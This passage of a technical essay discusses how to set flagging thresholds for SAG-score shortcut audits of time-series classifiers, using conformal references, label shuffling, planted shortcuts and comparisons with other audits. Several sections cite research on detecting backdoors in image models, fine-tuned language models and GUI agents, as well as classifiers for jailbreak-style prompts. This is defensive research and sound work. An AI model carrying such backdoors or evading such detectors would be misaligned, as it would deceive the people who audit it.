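The p-value calculation leaves out only one score and fits a curve to the rest. If two classes have shortcuts, the second one's score stays in the fit and widens the curve, so 0.14 no longer looks unusual. The anomaly index tolerates more shortcut classes because a few extreme values barely move a median. It fails once half the classes have shortcuts, for the same reason that it fails when a dataset has only two classes.

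With real models, the index can fail sooner. When Wang, Yao and colleagues planted separate backdoors in several classes of a traffic-sign model, Neural Cleanse had great difficulty once more than 8 of the 43 classes were affected. It could handle 3 of 10 classes on digits and 24 of 65 on one set of faces. On the traffic signs, the affected classes still needed smaller patches than the clean ones, so the scores ranked the classes correctly even after the threshold had stopped working.

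Wang, Xiang and colleagues report something similar for models in which every class was a target. They call outlier detection ill-posed in that case because no clean class is left for comparison. The scores still separated these classes almost perfectly from the classes of clean models, so detection needed a reference from outside the model.

Xiang and colleagues' detector handles models with several target classes using only the model's own scores. It first picks out a group of suspects, then estimates the median and the MAD from the remaining scores. On CIFAR-10 it recognised 85% to 95% of the models with several target classes, compared with 20% to 30% for Neural Cleanse, and it wrongly flagged 10% of clean models. However, its method of picking suspects relies on all the backdoors in a model using the same trigger, so that a pattern that works for one pair of classes also works for the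 others. Accidental shortcuts may not be connected in this way, and the marks of different clinics, for example, would not be.

A single shortcut can also raise the scores of classes that don't contain it, as it did in four of the two-class datasets of Ibarra and colleagues. More classes should weaken this effect. In a linear model with ten classes, a spike that identifies class A produces a gradient peak in another class only to the extent that the model confuses that class with A. If the model's errors on that class are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the gradient at the spike is only about a ninth as large as it would be if all the errors went to A. But if the class looks much like A, the model will mistake it for A more often than for any other class, and most of its errors will be of this kind. The class can then score nearly as high as A. One shortcut has then produced two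 high scores, and the p-value may no longer be low enough to flag either class.

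## Can reference datasets supply the threshold?

Two classes are too few for an outlier test, so an auditor with a two-class dataset needs clean scores from other datasets or from altered copies of the audited dataset. Both sources require extra training runs, and both give a false positive rate that holds only under certain assumptions.

### Scoring clean datasets first

Conformal calibration uses clean datasets as references. The auditor trains the same kind of network on each of n references, computes their SAG scores, and sees where the new dataset's score ranks among them. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a p-value for this kind of comparison. Their version looks for unusually low scores. For SAG scores, where high ones are suspicious, it becomes

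p = (1 + number of references that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If the new dataset is clean and comparable with the n references, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It therefore ranks first with probability 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of the scores. An auditor who flags a dataset only when it scores higher than every reference has an average false positive rate of at most 1/(n + 1).

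The 24 original datasets of Ibarra and colleagues can serve as references. Setting the threshold at the highest score among them, 0.1457, limits the average false positive rate to at most 1/25, or 4%. (Their paper does not include this calculation or the others below that use its scores.) This threshold flags the same 19 altered datasets as 0.15 does. The limit on false positives is a better argument for a threshold near 0.15 than the paper gives, but it applies only to datasets comparable with those 24. Lowering the threshold to the second-highest original score, 0.1036, doubles that limit to 8% and flags 22 altered datasets.

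Testing the originals against each other can't confirm the 4%. Exactly one of the 24 will beat the other 23, whatever the scores are.

The 4% is also an average over all the sets of 24 references an auditor might collect. An auditor who happens to collect only low-scoring references will have too low a threshold in every later audit. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the true rate for one fixed set of references. If the rule is to flag only scores that exceed all n references, the chance that the true rate exceeds q is (1 − q)ⁿ.

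| Clean references | Average false positive rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 38% | 14% |
| 24 | 4% | 29% | 8% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.6% | below 0.01% |

Each reference requires one training run. The auditor can reuse the scores for later audits, but the results of those audits are then linked, because one unlucky set of references affects them all. Bates and colleagues show that this can invalidate a test that combines many p-values into a single verdict. When there are many references and three times as many audited items, a standard method that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 20% of the time.

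The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still limits the expected share of flags that are false. But it needs small p-values, and with 24 references, no p-value can be below 4%. If a hospital audits ten datasets and wants at most 10% of its flags to be false, a dataset that beats every reference is flagged only if at least three others are flagged with it.

### When the references don't match

The 1/(n + 1) rate requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely when the new dataset is clean. *ConfHit* (2026) notes that independent draws from one source satisfy this. The condition usually fails when the reference datasets come from a public archive and the new dataset comes from one factory.

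Recording length is the most obvious difference. Pure noise would put nearly one in five two-class datasets above 0.15 if their recordings had 24 steps, but almost none if they had 900. The average over a mixture of lengths could still be 4%, but that doesn't help an auditor who has one dataset and knows its recording length.

The auditor could use only references of similar length. Five of the 24 originals have between 100 and 200 time steps, and their highest score is 0.063. Using that score as the threshold flags the altered versions of all five, including one that a threshold of 0.15 misses. But with only five references, the average false positive rate can be as high as 1/6, or 17%. If the auditor matched by domain instead, a heart dataset would have only three references, and the rate could be as high as 25%.

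*ConfHit* also mentions extensions for references that differ from the new case in a known way. These generally give more weight to references that resemble the new case. The auditor would therefore have to know how much more common such datasets are among those being audited than in the archive, and two dozen datasets are too few to estimate this.

Differences in training matter too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for backdoors in language models by comparing how further training changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed those of a few clean models. When the training recipes didn't match, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Rescaling the changes to a common size removed both false positives. The SAG score already makes a similar correction by dividing out the overall size of the gradients, but this doesn't correct for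 a recipe that changes how the gradient is spread over the time steps, for example by stopping training earlier.

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes a backdoor detector that trains up to 100 clean reference models on a small set of clean images, while the models it inspects have usually been trained on far more data. This mismatch was unavoidable, and it made the threshold too high because the references scored higher than well-trained clean models. On three image sets, the detector flagged no clean models but found only 77% of the backdoors on average.

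To lower the threshold, Xiang and colleagues treated the highest-scoring references as outliers. Discarding the top 20% raised average detection to 89%, and the false positive rate stayed at zero on two image sets but rose to 25% on the third. A rate of about 25% is expected if the references match the inspected models. With 20 of 100 references discarded and a nominal level of 5% applied to the other 80, a model is flagged when it outscores all but the top 24 of the original 100, which a clean model does about 25% of the time. The adjustment is therefore safe only when the references are known to score too high.

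The ideal reference is a clean dataset for the same task, but an auditor who had one could recommend training on that instead. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers in their paper on MM-BD. They agree that clean classifiers for the same task would make it easy to set a conformal threshold, but point out that anyone who had one could use it in place of the suspect classifier.

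Recent work nevertheless uses conformal thresholds. *IDEA* (2026), which studies backdoors in AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, sets one for every detector it compares. None of the six older methods in its comparison guaranteed a limit on false positives as originally published.

### Shuffling the auditor's own data

An auditor without suitable references can build a null distribution from the audited dataset itself, so that the recordings have the right length, domain and noise, and the network has the right training recipe. The usual way is to shuffle the labels, retrain the network and recompute the score. After k shuffles, the p-value is computed as before, with the shuffled datasets as references. Nineteen retrained networks are enough for a 5% level, and 99 are enough for a 1% level.

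Researchers developed such permutation tests to check whether a classifier's accuracy could be due to chance. Golland and Fischl applied them to classifiers that tell two groups of medical scans apart. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) compares shuffling the labels with shuffling each feature's values among examples of the same class, which tests a different hypothesis.

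| What the auditor shuffles | Hypothesis tested | Does a fixed spike still predict the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, among all recordings | Recordings and labels are unrelated | No |
| Values at every time step, separately, among all recordings | The same, and the time steps are also unrelated to each other | No |
| Values at every time step, separately, within each class | Only single time steps matter, not their combinations | Yes |
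| Values at one time step, among all recordings | That step is unrelated to the label and to the other steps | Only if it is at another step |

Shuffling each time step's values among recordings of the same class can't provide a threshold for point shortcuts. If every defective recording starts with a spike, they all still do after the shuffle, but the rest of each recording loses its shape. The network would then depend on the spike even more, so the shuffled datasets would probably score at least as high as the real one. Shuffling each time step's values among all recordings breaks the link between the spike and the label, but it also makes smooth curves jagged. Shuffling the labels breaks the link and leaves the recordings intact.

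Shuffling one time step tests whether that step matters. This is close to PermFIT, a feature-importance test by Mi and colleagues that measures how much a model's error grows when one feature is shuffled. According to *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026), PermFIT doesn't retrain the model, so it takes little compute. But a SAG score for the shuffled data requires training a new network, because the old one has already learned to respond to that step.

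Retraining also matters when the labels are shuffled. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that retraining the classifier after each shuffle tests whether any classifier could beat chance, while reusing the trained one tests only whether that classifier does.

Recordings from the same patient or machine must also share a label after shuffling, or the shuffled data will be unlike the real data. Wadduwage and colleagues therefore shuffle the labels of whole groups, which can leave very few possible arrangements. In one of their datasets, the two classes came from five strains of bacteria, two in one class and three in the other. There are only ten ways to divide five strains this way, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1 and the test can't reach the 5% level.

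### Why a memorising network is a doubtful comparison

Shuffling a dataset's labels removes the real evidence about the label, which a clean dataset still contains. A score far above those from shuffled datasets may therefore mean only that the network has learned to use real evidence that is concentrated in time.

Ibarra and colleagues did not train networks on shuffled labels. If the averaged gradients of such networks were pure noise, independent at each time step, a threshold set from them at the 5% level would flag 21 of the 24 original datasets, all except the three with the shortest recordings. The test would correctly reject the hypothesis that recordings and labels are unrelated, but nearly every flag would be useless to the auditor.

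Networks trained on shuffled labels seem to have different gradients. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) trained networks on shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of the training examples right, which they could do only by memorising them. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the plain gradient maps of these networks looked more random than those of networks trained on the true labels. This supports using gradients as explanations, since they depend on what the network has learned. But it is a problem for setting a threshold, because a more random gradient tends to be spread more evenly, which lowers the score.

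In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) measured how much a small change to one training example would affect the loss over the course of training. Only some examples had a large effect in real data, while nearly all did in random data. The result doesn't carry over directly to input gradients, because those are taken from a finished network. If it does hold for them, the class average depends on only some of the recordings in a clean network and on nearly all of them in a memorising one.

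The scores may differ in spread as well as level. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, compared what different networks had learned and concluded that there is one way to learn but many ways to memorise, so scores from shuffled labels could vary more between runs than scores from clean data. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the overall size of the gradients can predict how well a network does on new data, but differences in overall size don't affect the SAG score, which cancels them out.

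Scores from shuffled labels are most useful as a lower limit. If a dataset's score is no higher than these, its peak is not evidence of a shortcut. This check matters most for short recordings.

### Planting shortcuts of known strength

Clean reference datasets and shuffled labels help estimate the false-positive rate. To estimate the detection rate, the auditor can plant shortcuts in copies of the audited dataset, train a network on each copy, and count how many of the planted shortcuts score above ε. Using twenty copies requires 20 training runs for each kind of shortcut.

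These planted controls can't measure false positives, because every copy contains a shortcut and every flag is therefore correct. The unaltered dataset can't measure them either, because it may already contain shortcuts.

The planted shortcuts should vary in strength, since a tall spike in every recording of a class is the easiest to detect. The auditor can lower the spike, widen it, or leave it out of some recordings. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) similarly notes that the right threshold for finding altered examples in a backdoored dataset depends on their share, the type of attack and the dataset.

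Wadduwage and colleagues trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and varied the strength of an extra cue by rotating the first group by different angles. They then retrained the networks on other ways of dividing the ten digits into two groups of five. The p-value is the share of these divisions on which the network was at least as accurate as on the original one. Without rotation, a convolutional network was 98.5% accurate but had a p-value of 0.91, because it could separate almost any five digits from the rest.

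| Rotation of the first group | p-value, convolutional network | p-value, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| 5° | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 10° | 0.008 | 0.24 |
| 30° | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 45° | 0.008 | 0.34 |
| 90° | 0.008 | 0.012 |

With the convolutional network, the test missed the cue at a rotation of 5° and clearly detected it at 10°. With the transformer, a network that compares all parts of an image with each other, the test detected the cue at 30° but missed it again at 45°. So a detection rate measured at one strength, or with one network, doesn't reliably predict the rate at other strengths or with other networks. Wadduwage and colleagues treat a low p-value as a sign that a model has found a real signal. But a spike in every recording of one class would lower the p-value just as the rotation did, so their test can't replace a search for shortcuts.

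Planted shortcuts can also help choose ε. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) trains clean and poisoned reference models, then uses the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. On the scores of Ibarra and colleagues, this rule gives a threshold between 0.104 and 0.112, with a detection rate of 92% and a false positive rate of 4%. Both rates are probably too favourable, because they were measured on the same scores used to choose the threshold. The rule also needs datasets known to be clean, and it suits only shortcuts that resemble the planted ones.

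### A recipe for two classes

For a single two-class dataset, the auditor can use a narrower null that removes only the suspicious time step and keeps the real evidence. Nobody has tested the following procedure on SAG scores, but its arithmetic is simple and the main test takes seven training runs.

1. **Find the suspicious step.** Train one network and note the time step with the highest δ in the class that scores higher.
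2. **Make a repaired copy of the dataset.** In every recording of both classes, replace the value at that step with the average of its two neighbours. At the start or end of a recording, copy the one neighbour. Changing only one class could create a new shortcut.
3. **Retrain.** Train three new networks on the original dataset and three on the repaired copy, with the same recipe but different random starting points. Take the higher of the two class scores each time.
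4. **Compare.** Flag the dataset if all three original scores are higher than all three repaired scores.
5. **Measure the detection rate.** Plant shortcuts in the repaired copy, run steps 1 to 4 on each altered version, and count the flags.

Suppose the suspicious step is the first one, and the networks trained on the original dataset score 0.09, 0.11 and 0.12. Those trained on the repaired copy score 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. The highest repaired score, 0.06, is in effect the new ε, so the audit flags the dataset. A fixed threshold of 0.15 would have passed it.

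If the repair makes no difference to training, the six scores are exchangeable. Any three of the six are then equally likely to be the highest, and only one of the 20 possible sets of three produces a flag, so the false positive rate is 1/20, or 5%. With four networks on each side, it is 1/70, or 1.4%. The auditor leaves the first network out of the comparison because it was used to choose the step.

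The 5% false positive rate applies to datasets in which the suspicious step contains no information that its neighbours lack. Clean, smooth recordings come close to this, because real evidence usually covers several steps and remains after the repair. In jagged recordings, a single step may contain real evidence of its own, and the false positive rate will then be higher. If a shortcut is two or three steps wide, part of it remains after the repair, so the repaired scores stay high and the audit may miss it. Replacing a wider stretch would help, but it could also remove real evidence.

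Step 5 takes the most computation, since every planted shortcut needs seven separate runs. Twenty spikes at each of two heights take 280 runs, which is practical for a dataset the size of GunPoint but not for a large one. The auditor should place the spikes at random steps and in either class, and plant them in the repaired copy so that the model can't rely on the original suspect instead. Testing on held-out recordings without the planted spike also shows whether the spike harmed the model, so the auditor can report the detection rate for harmful spikes separately.

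A report of the result might read: "We flagged this class at a nominal false positive rate of 5%. The same procedure found 17 of 20 planted spikes that were two standard deviations high (95% interval 64–95%) and 9 of 20 that were one standard deviation high (26–66%). We did not test wider or moving shortcuts."

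## How do other shortcut audits decide what to flag?

Nobody has tested the repaired-copy procedure, but researchers have run other shortcut audits on photographs, medical data and text. These researchers also had to decide which scores to count as findings. Some audits set no threshold, while others require a suspect to pass several tests in a row.

### Ranking without a threshold

Drenkow and colleagues rank suspects instead of flagging them. Their method, G-AUDIT, takes each attribute recorded with the data, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, and gives it two scores. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

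utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute. Detectability measures how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the input. If the label affects the input, as a disease affects an X-ray, the researchers train this model separately on each class, so that it can't use signs of the disease to predict the attribute.

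An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high. A model can't use an attribute that leaves no trace in the input, and using one that is unrelated to the label doesn't improve its predictions. The table gives the scores for a collection of skin images labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
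| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers resized all the images to the same dimensions, but a network could still infer the original height and width, probably from traces of the camera or the clinic. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but had no link with the label, so it ranks low.

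A utility of 0.052 means little by itself. Drenkow and colleagues reject fixed thresholds because the values aren't comparable between datasets, which is also the trouble with SAG scores for recordings of different lengths. They offer a way to translate utility into possible harm instead:

1. Add an artificial mark that any model can detect, such as a watermark.
2. Vary how closely the mark follows the label, and train a model on each version.
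3. Test each model on images in which the mark always points to the wrong label.

The drop in AUC is a rough upper limit on the harm from a real attribute with the same utility. For the year, height and width of the skin images, the drop was about 0.2.

Even a clean dataset has a highest-ranked attribute, so someone still has to decide where to stop investigating. They can base that decision on the estimate of harm, but they also need domain knowledge, because a genuine sign of disease would have high utility and detectability too.

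*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses an older method that ranks classes. The method computes a heatmap of the important pixels for each image in a class, groups similar heatmaps into clusters, and scores the class by how cleanly the clusters separate. A high score suggests that the model uses a different kind of evidence for some of the images.

They ranked the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then looked for shortcuts by hand in the top 20, the bottom 20 and 63 random classes. Within the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of a likely shortcut. In the other two groups, the score predicted shortcuts about as well as chance. They still found occasional shortcuts there, so a low score doesn't mean a class is free of them.

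A high score can also have a cause other than a shortcut. In the class "swimming trunks", the top-ranked cluster contained valid pictures. The suspicious cluster, in which every picture showed a man's upper body, ranked third.

The cluster score and the SAG score should work best on different shortcuts, so an auditor could use both. If a fifth of a class's recordings start with a spike, the heatmaps of those recordings can form a separate cluster. If all the recordings start with a spike, there may be only one cluster, but the SAG score works best in this case.

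Anders and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about borrowing rules from backdoor detection. They added the same small grey patch to two versions of an image dataset. In the first version, they put the patch on images from all classes and relabelled those images "airplane". In the second, they put it only on real pictures of airplanes. A standard backdoor detector picked out the patched images perfectly in the first version (AUC 1.0) but did hardly better than chance in the second.

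### Comparing the model with a balanced one

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a classifier relies on the same parts of an image as a model trained to recognise a suspect attribute, such as the patient's sex. Its method, OSCAR, uses three models: the audited model, the attribute model, and a baseline trained for the same task as the audited model on data in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated.

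1. Divide every test image into regions, and rank the regions by their average heatmap value.
2. For each model, take the median rank of each region over all the images.
3. Use linear regression to remove whatever the baseline's ranks can predict from the ranks of the other two models.
4. Calculate the correlation between what remains of the two sets of ranks.

A high correlation means the audited model and the attribute model share something that the task doesn't explain. To test whether the correlation could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the regions 10,000 times and compute a p-value. They also resample the test images to get a 95% confidence interval.

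The researchers linked gender with blond hair in photographs of faces, and sex with fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Only 50 of the 10,000 training images in each dataset were counterexamples. They also linked sex with Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As the researchers added more counterexamples, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces.

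This suggests that OSCAR measures what a model relies on, not just what it encodes. For one network trained on the faces, a simple classifier could read gender from its internal features with an AUC of 0.982 when the link was nearly perfect, and still 0.972 when the training data were balanced.

The p-value is a poor guide to how serious a shortcut is, because it depends on the number of regions. With 64 regions, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant at the 5% level, but with 256 regions, about 0.12 is enough. The smaller regions may add no information, because the standard heatmaps for ResNet50, one of the networks tested, are 7 × 7 grids enlarged to fit the image. Correlations near 0.9 are convincing with either number of regions, but a weak one could become statistically significant just because the auditor drew smaller regions.

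Achara and colleagues recommend retraining a model until its correlation falls below a preset threshold. The significance test can't be used to set that threshold, because it tests only whether the correlation differs from zero, not whether it is large enough to do harm.

OSCAR also needs a recorded attribute and enough counterexamples to train the baseline. If every defective recording starts with a spike and no normal one does, the auditor can't balance the spike across the two classes by selecting recordings and would have to edit them, as in the repaired-copy procedure.

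### Reporting several thresholds

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, report results for many thresholds instead of choosing one. They study frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of spatial frequencies, often corresponding to a texture, that are enough for a model to recognise a class. For each ImageNet class, they search for a set of about 5% of all frequencies that gives the model a low loss on that class, and remove the rest from the test images. They flag the class if the share of its images that the model still recognises is above the threshold t.

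The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes were flagged. ResNet18 and ResNet50 are convolutional networks, ViT-b is a transformer, and CCT combines the two designs.

| Threshold t | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | ViT-b | CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 343 | 421 | 520 | 781 |
| 0.3 | 116 | 149 | 183 | 408 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 33 | 54 | 142 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

So the number of ImageNet classes flagged for a frequency shortcut depends heavily on t. It also depends on how many frequencies the filter keeps. For ResNet18 at t = 0.5, the number of flagged classes rose from 22 to 642 when the filter kept about 22% of the frequencies instead of 5%.

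Some conclusions don't depend on the threshold. CCT always has the most flagged classes, and all four models tend to do better on flagged classes than on the rest when tested on ordinary photographs, but worse when tested on paintings, cartoons or other renditions. But ResNet50 has more flagged classes than ResNet18 at low thresholds and fewer at 0.7. Results from a single threshold would not show which of these comparisons depend on the choice of threshold.

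The score counts only images of the class itself, a weakness that reporting many thresholds doesn't fix. The only class flagged for ResNet18 at t = 0.9 was "window screen". The model recognised 94% of the filtered images but only 66% of the intact ones, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that it relies mainly on the shortcut. But the score would also be high if the filter left a mesh-like pattern on every image and so made the model answer "window screen" each time. Applying the same filter to images from other classes would show whether this had happened.

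*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses a fixed threshold but reports how the results change with other thresholds. The audit covers classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a language model ignore its safety rules. The training data combine 18 datasets, many of which are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can often label a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. A typical classifier had an AUC of 0.996 on new prompts from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it.

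To find the features responsible, Fomin compares the weight of each feature in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out one dataset:

retention = the smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight without the dataset) / (weight with all datasets)

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A retention that is near zero or negative means its weight depends heavily on one dataset. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. The table gives the results for the 50 features with the largest weights in a classifier built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

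| Retention threshold | Features called shortcuts | Share of the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 28% |
| 0.7 | 28 | 56% |

The count doubles at each step, so the figure "28% of the top features are shortcuts" depends almost as much on the threshold as on the classifier. Retention also depends on the number of datasets, because it is the lowest of 18 ratios and adding a nineteenth dataset can lower it but not raise it.

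Removing the 14 flagged features changed the AUC on unseen datasets by only 0.1 percentage points, so Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. Because other features carry much of the same information, the classifier can do without any small group of features. The removal test therefore can't show which of the three thresholds is best.

A single summary figure can hide the choice of threshold. ShortcutScore, another method from 2026, has an average F1 of 0.64. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct, but doesn't count clean cases that an audit correctly passes. An audit that flagged everything would also have an F1 of 0.64 if 47% of the cases contained a shortcut.

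### Significance, size and replication

The strictest rule comes from Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, which audits text classifiers. A language model reads training examples and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each one as a small program that returns true or false for any text. A pattern counts as an exploited shortcut only if it passes all these tests:

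- **Significance.** The pattern is associated with a label in Fisher's exact test, after a correction for the number of patterns and labels tested.
- **Size.** The odds of the label are higher with the pattern than without it, by at least a minimum ratio.
- **Replication.** The association is again significant and large enough in a part of the data set aside for this purpose.
- **Reliance.** When another language model edits the pattern out of a text without changing the correct answer, the classifier's probability for the label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant.

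The size requirement deals with a problem that Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, had described five years earlier. They treated any link between a single word and a label as spurious, a position that other researchers dispute, and looked for such links with a significance test alone. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three equally common labels, a word unrelated to the labels should appear with each of them a third of the time. For a word that occurs n times, and has a given label in a share p̂ of those cases, the test statistic is

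z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), with p₀ = 1/3.

With 28,000 words to test, some would look biased by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level of 1% by the number of words. A word then needs a z of about 4.96 to be flagged. Solving the formula for p̂ shows that the p̂ needed to flag a word falls as the word becomes more frequent.

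| Occurrences of the word | Share with one label needed for a flag |
|---|---|
| 100 | 56.7% |
| 1,000 | 40.7% |
| 10,000 | 35.7% |
| 100,000 | 34.1% |

A real bias doesn't shrink in the same way. Suppose there are two labels, and the people who write the examples discard a share r of those that contain a certain word and have label 0. The word then appears with label 1 in a share 1/(2 − r) of cases, however many examples they write. If r is 10%, the share is 52.6% instead of 50%, and at the same z the test would typically flag the word after about 8,900 occurrences. If r is 1%, it would take about 970,000. Any bias will therefore become significant in a large enough dataset. Conversely, when Gardner and colleagues took a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words were significant, although the people who wrote the examples were just as biased.

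Small biases can still affect a model. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input. Words with the highest z for a label raised the probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with low-scoring words, and many of these high-scoring words were common ones with only a slight bias. However, single words are unnatural inputs, and a model may react less to the same words in a full sentence.

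Ravuru and Srivastava found that even a strong association between a pattern and a label in the data does not prove that a model uses the pattern. They applied their rule to MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, and ten patterns passed the first three tests. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. The results were the same in all three training runs. Neither model relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplied the odds of its label by ten.

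On two datasets of film reviews, the patterns that passed the data tests were mostly words that express an opinion. Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 of these patterns for reliance, and none passed. They consider this the right result, because such words are evidence of what the reviewer thought. But the edits had to preserve the opinion, so a review that lost one negative word probably kept or gained others. The result therefore shows that the model doesn't depend on any one of these words, but it may still rely on them as a group.

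The replication test protects against chance but not against biased data collection, since both parts of the data come from the same source.

### Which rules could work for the SAG score?

The SAG threshold sets a minimum effect size and doesn't test for significance, while the rule used by Gardner and colleagues does the opposite. A larger dataset therefore doesn't automatically push a clean class over the SAG threshold of 0.15. The table shows how the other rules could be adapted to SAG scores, although nobody has tried this.

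| Rule | Could it work for SAG? | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Yes, for an organisation that audits many similar datasets | Time to investigate the highest scores |
| Comparison with a balanced model | Only if there is already a suspect | A record of the suspect feature, and counterexamples |
| Several thresholds | Yes | Nothing extra |
| Significance test on counts | No, because the score isn't based on counts | – |
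| Replication | Yes | Enough recordings to split in half |
| Estimate of harm | Yes | Extra training runs |
| Leaving out one source | Yes | A record of where each example came from |

Reporting several thresholds is the easiest to adopt, since the auditor only has to count the flags again at each one.

To check for replication, the auditor could split the recordings in half, train a network on each half, and flag a class only if both scores exceed ε and both peaks fall on the same time step. If the averaged gradients were pure noise, the peaks would coincide about 1 time in 24 for recordings of 24 steps, and 1 in 150 for recordings of 150 steps. This check would help most with short recordings, where noise alone can produce scores close to 0.15. But real evidence at a fixed time step would also pass this test, and small datasets leave few recordings to average. Each half of GunPoint would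 have only about a dozen training recordings per class.

Drenkow and colleagues' estimate of harm could be used to tie ε to a loss of accuracy. The auditor could plant a spike in 60% of the defective recordings and 40% of the normal ones, then in 80% and 20%, and so on. For each version, the auditor would train a network, record its SAG score, and measure how much accuracy it loses when the spike points to the wrong class. The threshold ε would be the lowest score at which the loss becomes unacceptable. Unlike a detection rate, the loss shows how much damage an undetected spike could do. The threshold would apply only to spikes, and only to that network and dataset.

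If the recordings come from several clinics or machines, the auditor could use Fomin's approach and retrain the network without each source in turn. A peak that disappears when one clinic is left out probably depends on something specific to that clinic. However, a shortcut present at every clinic would pass this check.

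## When is a flagged class a false alarm?

A clean class can exceed the threshold because the peak in its gradient is an accident of the data or the training run. It can also exceed the threshold because the model concentrates on one time step containing legitimate evidence, which will still be there when the model is in use. A better threshold or more training runs can reduce the number of accidental flags, but neither can remove flags on legitimate features, because the SAG score measures how concentrated the gradient is, not whether the model should use the feature.

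### Peaks that come from the training run

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data give different gradients. With few examples, the difference can be very large. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) describes networks that learned to recognise heat stress in corals from molecular measurements. For each split of the thirteen samples, the researchers trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seed, and listed the features with the largest gradients in each. The lists scored between 0.00 and 0.06 on a stability index where 0 means random selection and 1 means identical lists. A t-test, which compares the classes directly, chose the same features every time. Earlier versions of the paper used the gradients to rank proteins above gene activity, but the later version withdraws that ranking as evidence about biology.

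Thirteen samples is an extreme case, but eight of the 24 datasets that Ibarra and colleagues used have 28 or fewer training recordings. Results can be stable, though. Achara and colleagues also warn that heatmaps can vary between seeds, but the correlations they calculated from many heatmaps changed little when they retrained their models.

Retraining can therefore expose many accidental flags, but a peak that stays at the same step may still be legitimate.

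### Why no threshold can settle it

Suppose two factories send an auditor identical datasets, in which defective runs start with a high measurement. At the first factory, the cause is a loose connector that the company is about to replace. At the second, it is a cracked tool that hits the metal too hard. With the same training recipe and random seed, both datasets produce the same network, gradients and SAG score, say 0.4. A threshold of 0.15 flags both datasets, and a threshold of 0.5 flags neither. No threshold can flag the shortcut at the first factory without also raising a false alarm at the second.

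The other ways to set a threshold (comparing classes, shuffling labels and repairing the suspicious step) have the same limit. They all use the same numbers, so they produce the same result for both factories.

Ibarra and colleagues define a shortcut as a set of "unintended features" that give high accuracy in training but don't generalise to the test data. Their formula includes neither the developer's intention nor the test data.

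### Datasets in which order hardly matters

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025), in *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, offer indirect evidence from the UCR archive on how common legitimate features at a fixed time step are. They shuffle the time steps of each dataset, using the same random order for every training and test recording, so step 1 might become step 87 throughout. This destroys the shape of the curves but keeps the values that belong to each step.

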